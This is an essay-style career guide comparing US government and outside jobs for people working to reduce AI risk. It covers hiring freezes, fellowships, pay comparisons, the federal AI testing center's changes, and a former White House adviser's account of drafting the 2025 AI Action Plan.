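# Working Inside the US Government or Outside It to Reduce AI Risk

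## The kinds of job being compared

People who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, whether through misuse, loss of human control or conflict between states, can work inside the US executive branch or outside it. Those inside draft and carry out federal policy as political appointees, career officials or temporary fellows. Those outside do technical research, test AI models, write policy proposals, lobby, or work for the companies that build the models. Some people do both during their careers.

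Thomas Lind was policy adviser to the National Cyber Director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy, until June 2026. In October he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. Anyone who makes that move ends up further from federal decisions and closer to the AI systems those decisions concern. Taking a government job also carries the risk of sudden dismissal. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentions a director of the federal center that tests AI models whom the administration hired in April 2026 and fired within days.

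### Posts inside the executive branch

Political appointees are officials chosen by the administration who serve at the president's pleasure and usually leave when the president does. There are about 4,000 across the executive branch, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in November 2025. About 225 work in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of more than 20 offices that serves the president directly and is commonly called the White House. The EOP has roughly 2,000 staff, so appointees make up about a tenth of it.

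Appointees' authority to make decisions varies widely. A cabinet secretary runs a department and can use its legal powers. A senior White House adviser advises and coordinates, usually without legal power to make decisions, and gets results by persuading the people who have it.

Civil servants are career employees whom agencies hire on merit and who normally stay when the president changes. They fill the rest of the White House posts and nearly all posts in the agencies. They have to advance the policies of whichever administration is in office, regardless of their own views. They seldom choose the direction of a policy, but they decide much of what it does in practice, such as how a rule is worded, which chips need an export license, and how a test measures whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. In its 2026 guide *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours judges that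 appointees tend to have more impact because they shape strategy. It advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time.

Policy fellows take a fixed-term placement, often with outside funding, in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Staff on loan keep their permanent employer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a state government or a qualifying nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. Agencies also lend staff to one another and to the White House, an arrangement called a detail. Fellows and borrowed staff answer to the head of the office that hosts them, even when someone else pays their salary. Most of them write drafts, brief officials and supply technical knowledge that the office lacks, and they make few decisions alone.

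Congress writes the laws, sets the federal budget and questions the agencies, and almost every policy job there is tied to one party or the other. Congress can override state laws, but state governments often move faster. In September 2025, for example, California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks.

### Work outside government

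Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. They work in universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Those in universities and nonprofits usually have wide freedom over what they study and publish, within what funders will support, but no way to make a company use their results.

Independent evaluators test models or review safety claims from outside both the government and the developer. Their weak point is access. Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or choose not to use them at all. Demand for their work is still growing. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech article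 from early December, the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee that will judge whether they keep to the accord to meet by 31 January 2027.

Think tanks produce research and proposals for officials who have little time to develop their own, and they supply new administrations with staff. Advocacy groups do some of the same work but lobby more, meeting lawmakers to press a position and getting constituents to call their senators. Neither can enact policy, and 80,000 Hours calls their influence "lumpy" in *The US AI policy landscape*, meaning that it is occasionally very large and mostly hard to predict.

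Employees of AI companies are closest to the technology. A safety team can change how a model behaves before anyone outside the company uses it, and policy staff can give officials the technical detail they need. But these employees serve the company, and its management decides what to build and when to release it.

Some organisations fall between the two categories. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work under government contract, analyses policy for federal agencies without being part of them. 80,000 Hours describes people moving to such contractors early in a career, or when their party is out of power, and then returning to government.

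### Terms for comparing the jobs

Formal power is legal authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has this authority over exports, so it can stop an American company from selling advanced chips to a foreign buyer. Informal power is the ability to influence people who hold formal power, by setting the agenda, coordinating, or being someone they trust. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, has convened agencies to discuss how to manage AI risks. OSTP did not control the agencies' budgets, but it affected how they spent them by choosing the agenda.

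Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get and more influential. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones and still make contacts that help more with the next job than working in an AI-focused post with no network would.

A policy window is a short period in which a crisis or political change makes a previously blocked policy possible. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

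Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose an engineer joins an agency and designs a good test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models. If the runner-up would have designed nearly the same test, the engineer's counterfactual impact is small, however important the test is. If a hiring freeze would otherwise have eliminated the job, the engineer's counterfactual impact includes most of the test's value. Counterfactual impact can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and people are likely to overestimate their own.

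### Who holds authority over AI in late 2026

No single federal office regulates AI. The most prominent body is a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name reflects an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute and puts no duties on private companies (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Five days after signing it, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

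The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating body. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role in managing them. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter also includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office. They have formal powers through their own posts, and the Force mainly adds access to the president.

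OSTP, under its director Michael Kratsios, has similar influence. The terminology order gave the president's science and technology assistant, a post Kratsios also holds, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". The definition's breadth could change which products fall under existing AI laws, but only Congress can enact it.

The third White House office is that of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, who had helped lead the administration's AI policy, left in November, and Trump nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. According to the first reports, she became acting director. According to a later report, Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which cites the news site Axios, Clayton is running the office until the Senate confirms her, and she is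 a senior adviser in the meantime. If that is right, Clayton now leads the intelligence community, the Force and the cyber office.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, has more formal power over AI than any of these White House offices, chiefly through export controls. Its power over the release of models is less clear, but an official's leverage over a company can evidently extend well beyond a licensing regime. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reports that the executive order on AI and cybersecurity Trump signed in June 2026 expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Yet over the summer Lutnick told Anthropic, a leading AI company, to take down two of its most powerful systems because of security concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber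 director*.

Commerce also houses the federal testing center, which has had three names:

- US AI Safety Institute, from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced it.
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025.
- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which replaced the second name after the order of 29 September 2026 and was in use by 12 October.

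The center's latest name came with a shift in who directs its work. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center around April 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political considerations will influence the findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Someone who takes a technical post in Commerce may therefore have managers in the White House, and the organisation chart is a poor guide to who will read the results.

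The Justice Department can prosecute, unlike Clayton's Force. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its contact point with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### How the career advice developed

Much of the published advice on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, which argued in 2019 that a significant number of people should build expertise in US policy on the long-term effects of AI. Its staff had interviewed three senior government officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers and various researchers and outside advisers. The organisation thought there was room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant questions. It also called the path high-risk and high-reward,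 since a whole career in it might achieve little.

The July 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) changed "a chance" of little impact to "a significant chance". It also explained why an individual official might matter. One of its arguments divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gave about $425 million a year for each political appointee and $700,000 for each federal employee. 80,000 Hours treated these figures as closer to an upper bound, because the calculation counts the same money at several levels. The arithmetic also contains an error. The stated budget of $1.2 trillion would give each of 4,000 appointees $300 million, while $425 million each would require a budget of $1.7 trillion. Money is also a weak measure of impact, because an export rule or an agreement between AI developers can matter a great deal and cost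 the government very little.

The interviews in that version are more informative. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could describe a large positive effect of their work, though 80,000 Hours could not check their accounts. They said they had more often stopped an unintentionally harmful policy than achieved something remarkable. Someone who judges a government career by its visible achievements would miss most of these effects.

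By November 2025 the question had shifted from whether to work in US AI policy to where to work in it. *The US AI policy landscape* covers five kinds of institution: the White House, federal departments, Congress, the states, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It still recommends building general career capital first, even in jobs unrelated to AI. Unlike the early advice, though, it says that readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should probably turn to AI sooner, for instance through congressional staff jobs, where promotion can be quick.

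The 2026 guide emphasizes implementation. 80,000 Hours illustrates the point with the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl drove the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. Public demand for AI regulation could likewise produce rules that target an outdated danger. 80,000 Hours recommends government work to people who suit it, but warns that such work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance paths. It describes the review behind the guide as medium-depth, and an analogy with drug policy cannot show how much difference one more competent official would make.

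The argument for working inside the US government starts with its authority over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain. A good proposal changes nothing until an official turns it into a rule that works. People already in government can also act when an opportunity to change policy arises, while those who only start looking for a job then may arrive too late.

People who prefer to work outside government can answer that an official has to advance the president's policies, works mostly with colleagues who have other priorities, and may lose the job after the next election. An outsider can spend years on one technical problem or one proposal. A mistaken think-tank report is also far easier to correct than a mistaken federal policy.

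## Getting hired: freezes, vetting, fellowships and pay

A federal agency needs a vacancy and permission to fill it before it can hire anyone. Since January 2025, most agencies have found it hard to get permission to fill career posts, while political appointees have been exempt from the restrictions. The hiring route therefore matters for someone who wants to work on AI risk inside government, because two people with the same skills can wait very different lengths of time.

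### Competing for a civil service job

Before an engineer can apply for a permanent job testing AI models at the Commerce Department, a manager must get approval for the vacancy, find or write a description of the position, and draft an announcement with the agency's personnel staff. The personnel staff, sometimes helped by technical experts, then screen the applications and give the manager a "certificate", a ranked list of candidates. The manager interviews some of them and picks one, who undergoes a background check before starting work.

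Screening can eliminate good technical candidates. For years the usual screen was a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, calls this questionnaire "effectively worthless" for finding technical talent. Its author, who used to work on hiring at the White House Office of Management and Budget, describes a nationally recognized programmer whom the Defense Department at first rejected because the résumé's wording did not match the official keywords. Applicants who knew the system could mark themselves "expert" in every category, and nobody checked.

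The better method is to have practitioners review each résumé and then give applicants a coding exercise or a structured interview. Agencies have used it sparingly because it takes a lot of time from experts they need for other work.

A place on the certificate doesn't guarantee a job offer. FAS describes candidates whose eligibility expired before anyone made them an offer, and managers who started a new search because they didn't know another agency had already screened people for the same kind of job. Veterans' preference, the legal advantage that eligible veterans get in federal hiring, applies differently to outside competitions and internal promotions, so agencies that share a list across the two are often unsure which rules to follow.

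Applicants can do little about most of these delays. According to 80,000 Hours, though, a policy master's degree, law degree or relevant PhD can let them join the bureaucracy at a higher level. This matters because the organization advises against starting in a junior civil service post.

### The hiring freeze and its successors

President Trump froze civilian hiring on his first day in office, and then renewed the policy three times:

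- 20 January 2025: Agencies may not fill any civilian post that was vacant at noon that day, or create new ones. The freeze ends when OMB issues a plan to shrink the workforce, due within 90 days. The text is in Federal Register's *Hiring Freeze* (2025).
- 17 April 2025: Trump extends the freeze to 15 July and expressly exempts the Executive Office of the President, in White House's *Extension of Hiring Freeze* (2025).
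- 7 July 2025: Trump extends it to 15 October and adds a quick approval procedure for departments, in White House's *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025).
- 15 October 2025: Trump replaces it with Executive Order 14356, White House's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025), which has no end date.

Military personnel, political appointees, and jobs related to national security, immigration enforcement or public safety were exempt throughout. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, could grant further exemptions.

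The three memoranda of January, April and July also exempted Schedule A, a hiring authority that agencies use for some fellowships and other jobs where a normal competition is impractical. The October order drops Schedule A from the exceptions and adds Schedule G, a category for policy officials who leave with the administration. A fellow can still be hired, but may now need approval from a presidential appointee.

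In February 2025, Trump had also ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued with the April extension, applied this ratio to the period after the freeze. In *Everyone Has a Plan*, OPM's director, Kupor (2025), said that the administration had hired roughly 68,000 people that year and exceeded its goal of four departures per hire. If so, more than 272,000 people left.

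The October order keeps the general ban on filling vacancies, but an agency can now fill a post if its Strategic Hiring Committee approves. In practice the order works more like a permanent approval procedure than a freeze, since an agency can hire if its leaders want to. Government Executive (2025), a news outlet for federal employees, described the order as "effectively indefinitely extending" the freeze, which is a fair reading of the legal text.

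*Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (Vought and Kupor, 2025) told agencies that each committee should have five to nine members, most of them political appointees, including the chair. Members should use their own judgment and not simply defer to the managers who ask for staff. The four-to-one ratio remained in force for each agency until it submitted an annual staffing plan, due by 1 December 2025. Until then, agencies could count only departures from the fiscal year that had begun in October, so an agency that had lost hundreds of people in the resignations of early 2025 could not use those losses to justify new hires.

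The rules in force in late 2026 are more favorable to technologists. Kupor (2026), in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, asked agencies to reserve posts and money for technology staff, including AI specialists, in plans due on 30 September. At least 33% of outside hires in the 2027 fiscal year should be early in their careers. At least 60% of outside hires for competitive posts should come from shared lists of candidates, and every outside hire should pass a proper assessment instead of only filling in a questionnaire. Agencies that expect to miss a target must explain why.

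This guidance does not include the ratio of departures to hires, but the committees remain. Kupor wants new posts, including technology posts, to be outside the Washington area when the work allows. This could help an engineer who would rather not move to Washington, but a post in another city offers fewer chances to meet the people who make AI policy.

### Why newcomers lost most

A freeze blocks outside hires, but all three memoranda and the October order let agencies reassign existing staff to their highest priorities. A Commerce Department economist could therefore transfer to an AI project, while a better-qualified AI researcher outside government could not apply. Agencies filling exempt vacancies still had to follow the usual rules that help displaced federal employees find new posts, according to OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Agencies also could not hire contractors to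 get around the freeze.

New hires were also at risk of dismissal, because many were still on probation. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees at 18 agencies in its first two months, according to court documents reported by Fortune and cited in UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965* (2026).

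The age figures fit this account. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that people under 30 made up 8.9% of federal employees in September 2024 and 7.9% in January 2026. Its officials blamed the hiring freeze and the dismissal of probationary staff, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026), but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

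MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* (2026) reports another analysis by the Partnership, which found that agencies hired people into jobs matching 20,557 of those vacated under the deferred resignation program. The program paid employees for months if they agreed to quit. About 63% of the new hires had never worked for the federal government, so agencies did hire outsiders during the freeze. In jobs on the main federal pay scale, the new hires came in 1.4 grades lower on average than the people they replaced. Many of the vacated jobs, such as thousands of customer service posts at the Internal Revenue Service, have nothing to do with AI.

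These figures don't show how many AI posts disappeared, but the rules show which posts were best protected. White House jobs at OSTP were exempt, as were posts related to national security, although agencies had to consult OPM about the scope of the national security exemption. Even a post that clearly qualified could still be blocked. Washington Examiner's *Trump extends hiring freeze to July* (2025) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had started a separate freeze at the Pentagon, the largest national security employer.

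The federal testing center could also get around the freeze because it belongs to a cabinet department. From July 2025, it could make a hire one business day after the department's secretary, the secretary's chief of staff or a presidential appointee had approved it in writing and sent OPM a copy. The secretary can still approve individual hires under the October order. An AI expert could therefore start fairly soon if the Commerce Secretary wanted to hire them, but might wait indefinitely if only a mid-level manager did.

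Outsiders will also find it harder to measure what happens next to the federal workforce. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* (Heckman, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that OPM had disabled public access to two workforce dashboards while it reviewed the underlying data.

### Tech Force

The administration began recruiting again before it had finished cutting staff. In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which aimed to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years each. It later added a cybersecurity track and agency versions such as NASA Force and War Force. In November 2026 Kupor said that more department-specific tracks would follow (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

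Tech Force uses pooled hiring, in which OPM publishes one announcement, tests all the applicants and gives agencies a shared list to choose from. In August 2026 officials were about to add interviews by AI, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. A system made by CodeSignal asks applicants standard questions and records their answers, which hiring managers can evaluate later.

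Tech Force was slow to place engineers at first. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports 10 engineers in May and about 60 in June. By mid-November, eleven months after the launch, about 500 had started, half the original goal. Kupor said the program was "going really well", but FedScoop also cites slow onboarding and veterans' preference as obstacles. The program had the personal backing of OPM's director, so an ordinary applicant without such a sponsor should probably not expect to be hired faster.

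FAS identified the weakness in pooled hiring several months earlier. Agencies share the screening, but each still conducts interviews and makes offers on its own schedule. Many also distrust tests they did not run, so they screen candidates again and use up the time that pooling was meant to save. FAS wants agencies to commit to funded posts before OPM recruits anyone, hold interviews on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. It points to earlier successes during the Biden administration's infrastructure program, when OPM and seven agencies hired roughly 5,000 people through a pooled effort and the Agriculture Department took 39 personnel specialists from a single list.

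Tech Force reverses part of the damage to early-career hiring, but its engineers mainly help agencies build software and adopt AI rather than work on AI safety. Someone who cares about catastrophic risk would join mostly for the career capital, unless their placement involves model security or cyber defense. There is no fast route from the two-year term to a permanent job, though a House bill sponsored by James Walkinshaw would create one (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

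Students can also apply for the CyberAI Scholarship for Service, which pays for study that combines AI and cybersecurity. In return, graduates work in a related government job for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Kupor told agencies in his July guidance to recruit from the program.

### Political appointments and party ties

Most political appointments don't require a job announcement or a ranked list of candidates. The White House or an agency head picks someone, staff check the person's background and politics, and the person starts work. A few of the highest posts also need Senate confirmation, which can add months. The hiring freeze never applied to these jobs, so in 2025 an appointment could be the quickest way into an agency that was turning away career applicants.

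Getting noticed takes a long time. 80,000 Hours says jobs in the Executive Office of the President are among the hardest to get and often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. It recommends building those relationships through campaign work, published writing and many conversations. Someone trying to enter a new area of Washington might have 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings before learning which jobs are realistic.

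Political appointees almost always need ties to the president's party. According to 80,000 Hours, any earlier association with one party, including a donation, effectively commits a person to that party for many jobs and may exclude them from appointments while the other party holds the White House. Larger donations to federal candidates are easy to find because public records list them under the donor's name. A 24-year-old who gives a few hundred dollars to a congressional candidate because of the candidate's position on AI may lose the chance at some White House jobs in the 2030s.

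Agencies are supposed to ignore party when they hire career staff. The October 2025 order makes this harder to guarantee, because political appointees now hold most of the seats on the committees that approve vacancies. Vought and Kupor reminded agencies that, under the administration's Merit Hiring Plan, their leaders should "function as a hiring committee" when choosing among candidates. An appointee can therefore influence both whether a career post opens and who gets it.

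*Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Talking Points Memo, describes Kupor touring campuses and conservative media shows in autumn 2026 to recruit young people. A former personnel chief at the Internal Revenue Service took his message as code for the kind of people the administration wants. The tour shows which audience OPM is trying to reach, but not that agencies reject qualified career applicants because of their politics. An applicant with no public party record probably faces less risk of that than one who has worked for Democrats.

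Approval can also come undone after the hire, as it did in April 2026 for the testing center's director.

### Fellowships and loans

A fellowship is often the best way in for newcomers, because the program finds the placement and usually pays the salary. The best-known in AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for one or two years. *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, Wildeford's list of openings from summer 2025, gives the fellowship's pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows. Applications for the 2026 group closed on 28 August 2025 and training began in January, so successful applicants waited about four months to start.

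Wildeford, who works at a think tank and chose programs he personally endorses for his list, also cites a 100% placement rate for Horizon fellows. That is reassuring for someone afraid of being left without a post, but it is much weaker evidence about the odds of working in the executive branch, because a fellow who ends up at a think tank counts as placed. The rate also excludes applicants Horizon turned down. Wildeford writes that many alumni have moved into permanent jobs at the National Security Council, OSTP and Commerce, but he gives no numbers.

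Outside funding for fellows is controversial because it lets a donor choose which experts a short-staffed office gets for free. An older career guide from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for AI policy work, lists a technology policy fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It was for people "seeking to mitigate long-term AI (or biosecurity) risks". A critic can object that officials who rely on such fellows will hear more about the donor's concerns than about other problems, such as discrimination by algorithms, even if no fellow takes instructions from the donor.

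A defender can reply that the host office chooses the fellow, supervises the work and can reject every draft, and that without fellows it might have to get its technical advice from company lobbyists. That rebuts the charge that donors control policy, but donors may still influence which issues get attention. Offices can reduce that problem by drawing fellows from programs with different funders and disclosing who pays.

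Some fellowships on current lists may no longer be open. The 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours still recommends the Presidential Management Fellowship, long the main federal program for people with new graduate degrees, although Trump ordered it ended in February 2025. Kupor's 2026 guidance on early-career hiring lists internships and recent-graduate posts under the federal Pathways Programs, along with the newer Early Career Talent Network, but does not mention the fellowship. Applicants can check its status with OPM before planning around it.

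Joining an agency on loan suits people who already work for a university or nonprofit. The agency and the employer agree on the duties, the length of the stay and who pays. Federal rules require the person to have worked for that employer for at least 90 days, and a nonprofit must first obtain certification that it qualifies.

The freeze covered federal appointments of any length. A researcher on loan who stays on a university's payroll does not need one, so this route probably remained open when ordinary hiring closed. Loans can still stall, for instance when a department head doesn't want to lose a good colleague for a year or when the university and the agency cannot agree on who pays.

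Princeton University ran a similar program in 2025. It offered fellows $130,000 to $180,000 for a year at a federal or state agency, such as the federal testing center or OSTP. Fellows were to assess risks, evaluate AI systems and advise agency leaders. Applicants needed an advanced degree and at least seven years of experience in AI or technology policy.

### Citizenship and security clearances

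Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so researchers without it will mostly have to work outside government. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents. Horizon accepts non-citizens as fellows if they can already work in the United States, but they will find far more hosts among think tanks than federal agencies. Wildeford's list includes policy jobs open to foreigners at RAND, the Center for a New American Security and his own employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

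Some AI posts also require a security clearance, the government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the applicant. Investigators then look at the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, among other things. The investigation often takes months, and long periods abroad or close relatives in other countries can lengthen it. AI researchers are especially likely to have such ties because the field is so international.

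When two candidates are otherwise equal, a security clearance can decide who gets hired. Someone who already has one, perhaps from classified work at RAND, can start sooner than someone who needs a new investigation.

### What the jobs pay

The best public comparison is between advertisements for similar jobs in Washington. In June 2026 OMB was looking for someone with a top secret clearance to lead a team on federal AI policy at $169,279 a year, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Supervisory Program Analyst, Artificial Intelligence*. Two nonprofits also advertised jobs that summer, in the board's *Head of US Policy* and *Chief of Staff, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. The board uses AI to write its job descriptions and warns that they may contain inconsistencies, so applicants should check the original advertisements.

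| Job | Employer | Advertised pay | Deadline or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for federal AI policy | OMB | $169,279 | June 2026 |
| Head of US policy | GovAI, a research institute | $170,000–$205,000 | August 2026 |
| Grantmaking and chief of staff posts in AI policy | Coefficient Giving | $164,500–$255,500 | August 2026 |
| Researcher or senior researcher | IAPS | $81,000–$220,000 | August 2025 |
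| Policy fellow placed in an agency | Princeton University | $130,000–$180,000 | Summer 2025 |
| Policy analyst or director | Encode, an advocacy group | $110,000 or more | Summer 2025 |
| Horizon fellow | Horizon | $113,000, or $75,000 for juniors | August 2025 |

The senior jobs pay almost the same at the bottom of their ranges. GovAI's minimum is $721 above the OMB figure, and Coefficient Giving's is $4,779 below it. The maximums are much higher than the OMB figure, by $35,721 at GovAI and $86,221 at Coefficient Giving.

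Even that overstates the gap. The OMB post requires experience equivalent to grade 14 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which suggests the post is at grade 15, the highest. The single figure is therefore probably the starting salary, with room for raises. Coefficient Giving's range covers several jobs, from early-career to senior, so a mid-level hire would not earn the maximum. A policy expert who turns down a government job because of pay alone may be overestimating how much money they would give up by taking it.

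Of these jobs, the Princeton fellowship is the closest to technical work at the federal testing center, and it paid at most $180,000. AI companies compete hard for people who can evaluate or train advanced models, and they usually offer stock as well as salary. An engineer who leaves such a company for the center would probably take a much larger pay cut than a policy researcher who leaves a think tank for OMB. Government ethics rules may also limit what the engineer can do with the stock.

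## What a senior White House adviser can change

Dean Ball was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology at OSTP from April to August 2025. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he later named the National Security Council (NSC) and OMB as the main White House offices that can do more than advise. The others cannot order an agency to act. They also run no programs, award no grants and issue no licenses, so an adviser who wants safer AI has to get a department to act.

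### How advisers get agencies to act

An instruction from the president is the most useful thing an adviser can have. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, a national strategy for AI, and OSTP led the writing. Ball could therefore approach any agency with a task the president had set.

Being close to the president also helps White House staff, even when other people only imagine the closeness. According to Ball, outsiders will say they spoke with "The White House" after exchanging texts with a staffer in their twenties who can't walk around the West Wing unescorted.

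Ball expected to need a promotion to special assistant to the president. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left, he says that titles did not matter below the top rank, assistant to the president, which his boss Michael Kratsios held. Staff brought in whoever could help them with a problem. Ball estimates that the chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead, so an adviser who can explain an AI issue immediately is valuable. He asked former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term how they had managed, and he took one person's advice to visit the agencies in person.

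The White House can also call meetings that officials and executives find hard to refuse. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, describes one in a 2024 interview with the think tank CSIS, *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance*. In September 2024, the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council met with AI companies, chip companies, data-center builders and utilities to find out what was delaying new data centers and their power supply. Buchanan says companies later reported that the government was issuing permits faster. He worked in the chief of staff's office, and an adviser in a less powerful office would probably have struggled to assemble that group.

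An adviser's influence also depends on how the president organizes the White House. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who headed both the NSC and the State Department, reorganized the council. OSTP took over by default many technology policies that the two offices had shared, and Ball got anything vaguely related to AI. This raised OSTP's standing inside the White House but may have weakened it against the agencies, because a cabinet secretary can more easily resist a White House request that the NSC hasn't joined. OSTP was also small. Ball says it had 25 or 30 staff when he left, and former employees told him it had about 150 under Biden.

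### The AI Action Plan from first draft to clearance

The White House uses the interagency process to get agencies to agree on a policy. In Washington jargon, an agency with a stake in the policy has "equities" in it, and its approval is "clearance". The person who "holds the pen" keeps the master text and decides what to do when two agencies want incompatible wording. Ball held the pen on the Action Plan for most of its drafting.

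Normally the White House invites every agency with a stake in a policy to discuss it, then circulates drafts until the agencies agree. The executive orders that accompanied the Action Plan went through this process because orders bind federal agencies. The plan contained only recommendations, so Ball could design a lighter process, which he checked with his superiors.

Ball spent much of his first two weeks writing. The published plan has three pillars, several dozen objectives and more than 90 recommendations. Each objective has two to six actions that agencies can take under existing laws and budgets. Ball says about 75% of the final plan was in place by late April. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview, he gives a range of two thirds to 75% and compares the April draft to a blurry image that the agencies' comments brought into focus.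 The agencies therefore changed little of the plan's direction but may have supplied much of the detail that made it usable.

Ball then split up the draft so that each agency received only the objectives that concerned it. If one of five recommendations under an objective named the Energy Department, for example, the department got all five, so that it could see what other agencies would be doing. The Commerce Department saw nearly everything because the draft named it so often. This created 20 to 40 small interagency processes running at the same time.

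This kept officials from commenting on subjects outside their field. It also reduced the risk of a leak, which Ball describes as a common way to kill a proposal. An opponent gives a draft to a newspaper, and senior officials read about it and get angry.

Much of the persuasion took place before any meeting. An adviser has to find a cooperative official in each agency, work out what that official's boss wants, and learn where the agencies' goals conflict. Ball tried to settle the main points privately, so that participants could confirm them at the meeting and move on to implementation. The most difficult agencies were those that routed all White House contact through their top offices. He calls his first interagency meeting "a disaster" that a West Wing colleague rescued, but after his fourth, a veteran staffer congratulated him.

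He also practiced with language models by describing an idea in general terms and asking how, for example, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission might object to it. The White House bans language models from its computers, and Ball says he never showed them the plan's text.

The other White House offices got the complete plan about a month before its release and could comment on all of it. The agencies saw the whole text only at the end, and even then each had to approve only its own parts. This process took about two and a half months, several times as long as the first draft took. Part of that time was spent persuading agency leaders, and Ball says none of them called the West Wing in surprise afterward.

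Trump presented the plan on 23 July 2025, at an event where the vice president and five cabinet secretaries also spoke. Trump also signed the accompanying executive orders there. Ball says he led the drafting of those orders. A launch like this pushes everyone involved to finish, because nobody wants to be responsible for an unfinished document when the president is about to speak. The event also showed the agencies that the president cared about the plan.

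### Five minutes per decision

Ball could give few other issues that much attention. He describes a typical morning's requests. A State Department official is about to speak in Indonesia, and OSTP has two hours to approve the remarks. Another department has $27 million left over for modernizing its technology and wants to know how to spend it. Three large countries are sending delegations next week to discuss AI. On the first day a new adviser may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about each request. That falls to closer to ten minutes by the second week and to five at most by the end of the first month.

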